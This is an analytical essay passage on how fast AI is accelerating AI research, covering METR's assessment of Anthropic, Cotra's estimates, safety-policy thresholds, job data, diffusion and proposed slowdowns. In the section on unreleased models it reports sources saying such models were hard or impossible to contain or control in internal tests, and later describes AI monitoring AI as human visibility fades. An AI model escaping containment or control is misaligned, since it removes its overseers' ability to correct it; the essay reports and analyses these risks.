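The estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR worked from records and did not try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

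Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks and has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

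METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest of these. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

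Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outsider would most need to estimate *T*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment for that.

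The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents an earlier speed-up, beginning around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Running a ministry or a large firm involves many such tasks, as does deciding which research is worth doing. If AI improves slowly at choosing research, the acceleration could fade before superintelligence.

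### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. Let *s* be the old growth rate from software and *c* the growth rate from computing power. If total growth doubles while *c* stays the same, software has to contribute 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its earlier contribution. That is 3 times if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if software used to contribute twice as much as computing power.

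Better software in turn takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find during the months of faster progress.

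In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff put the average at about 12 times. The agreement is limited evidence, since METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's answer depends heavily on the square root. Her calculation is also partly reassuring, because if a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace, experiments and computing power are holding research back a good deal, as people who expect a slow takeoff have argued.

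How soon superintelligence arrives depends heavily on whether AI progress keeps accelerating. If progress holds steady at twice the old pace, what would have taken ten years would take five. If the pace keeps doubling each year, to four and then eight times the old pace, it would take two and a half. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR's assessment can't confirm that the acceleration is compounding, because a single year of faster progress fits either pattern.

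Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the result unsurprising but notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the software feedback loop.) He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

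### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for this kind of acceleration in its safety policy. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring more acceleration.

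Anthropic took the second route, basing its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, in which it concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. By Anthropic's account, then, no released model can yet do most AI research, so the interval that *T* measures has probably not begun.

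Expectations are worth counting because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will act late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

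The announcement is less useful for judging timing than it sounds, because Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

### Models that the public does not have

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources who know about the two companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. They also said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models' abilities are on public record. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The models are not superintelligent,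 because they do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

Employees at AI companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. That would widen the gap between the pace of AI research and the pace at which AI replaces people, because the strongest models would help build their successors while firms and governments replaced people with weaker ones. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but slower releases alone would delay the erosion of human influence more than they would delay superintelligence. Slower training would delay superintelligence more directly, and Anthropic says it has already delayed part of the training of one recent model to allow for more security.

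### Jobs, and what they leave out

So far the replacement of workers is hard to see in national figures. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. Even if all 208,000 were in the United States, they would be about 0.13 per cent of its roughly 160 million jobs. The bank sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above trend, so the AI boom may have added more jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI.

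Layoffs are a poor guide to how fast AI is replacing people, though. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and they can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) reported stalled hiring alongside the 4.0 per cent unemployment rate. The stalled hiring might be an early effect of AI or just the result of a weak economy, and one month's figures aren't enough to determine which.

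People can also keep their jobs but lose many of the decisions they used to make. The head of one software team wrote in an online discussion that senior engineers at the company no longer write code by hand. Some tickets that once took a week now take an hour's meeting and two hours of supervised work by Claude, and the staff spend about a third of their time reviewing code. Employment statistics would not show this change. Someone in a state agency replied that nothing there had changed in eighteen months, and another person close to the public sector has only a government chatbot that can't act on its own. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that AI is spreading unevenly, and slowly in government, where gradual disempowerment would do some of its worst damage.

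A direct measure of how far AI has replaced people would track how many decisions they leave to it, how often they overrule it, and whether an office could still function if it were switched off. No standard statistic does this. The nearest evidence comes from the AI companies, which are probably further along than anyone else. Anthropic warns investors that as Claude speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", which people may then find difficult to understand and control. In response, it plans to record critical development work and have AI look for worrying behaviour by staff and other AI systems. Gradual disempowerment within a single firm might look much like this, with people needing AI to monitor AI.

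### Slow diffusion cuts both ways

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of social change to depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology from the laboratory into firms, governments and daily life. They think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do, however quickly the models improve. Two of them had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal".

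The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, forecasts AI's abilities and its use separately. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. He calls the further time until AI actually does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25 per cent chance that it is shorter than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is shorter than ten. If the two timings are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI does half of those jobs within another three years is about 6 per cent. Alexander considers the longer end of the range irrelevant because he thinks other changes will by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete, a view close to the timing objection.

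Slow diffusion protects people for a while, because a government still depends on workers who haven't been replaced. But it also makes superintelligence more likely to arrive before gradual disempowerment is complete. Suppose that superintelligence arrives five years after broad automation. If human influence would take ten years to erode, half of the erosion would have happened by then. If slower diffusion stretched the erosion to twenty years, only a quarter would have happened. This assumes that research doesn't slow down as well. Laboratories have little reason to wait for wider adoption, because they can use a new model before the public has heard of it.

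AI companies do need money. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). If customers adopted AI too slowly to pay for that, research would probably slow too, and *T* would lengthen along with *E*. Investors can cover the shortfall for some time, but perhaps not for a decade.

Kapoor and colleagues would also question whether superintelligence would end the slow process. They call it technological determinism to believe that superintelligence would simply remove society's obstacles.

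Low unemployment in 2026 is evidence that people have not yet lost much, but it is very weak evidence about how much time they have left, because it fits a fast takeoff as well as a slow one. Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a fast takeoff in which AI improves itself for months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less. People outside the AI companies would notice little until near the end.

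### What a deliberate slowdown would change

While METR was still working, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Governments could also block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

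The effect of the waits on *T* depends on how many generations of models lie between broad automation and superintelligence. With five generations, the waits would add between 10 and 15 months. If *T* would otherwise be two years and people's influence takes twenty years to erode, they would have lost about 15 per cent of it when superintelligence arrived, instead of 10 per cent. Stretching *T* to twenty years through 90-day waits alone would take about 80 of them. Companies might avoid the rule by making each model only slightly stronger than the last, or keep working with older models during the wait.

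A wait of this kind slows research but not the use of existing models. Firms and governments could keep replacing people during the wait, so a longer one also gives gradual disempowerment more time to unfold. The wait may still be worthwhile, because people would have longer to test the models and to pass laws while politicians still need their votes. Cotra favours slowing down if it gives the world a year or two to absorb one century's worth of technology before the next century's worth arrives. But the extra time helps against gradual disempowerment only if people use it to secure their influence.

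No single company is likely to be the first to slow down, either. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.
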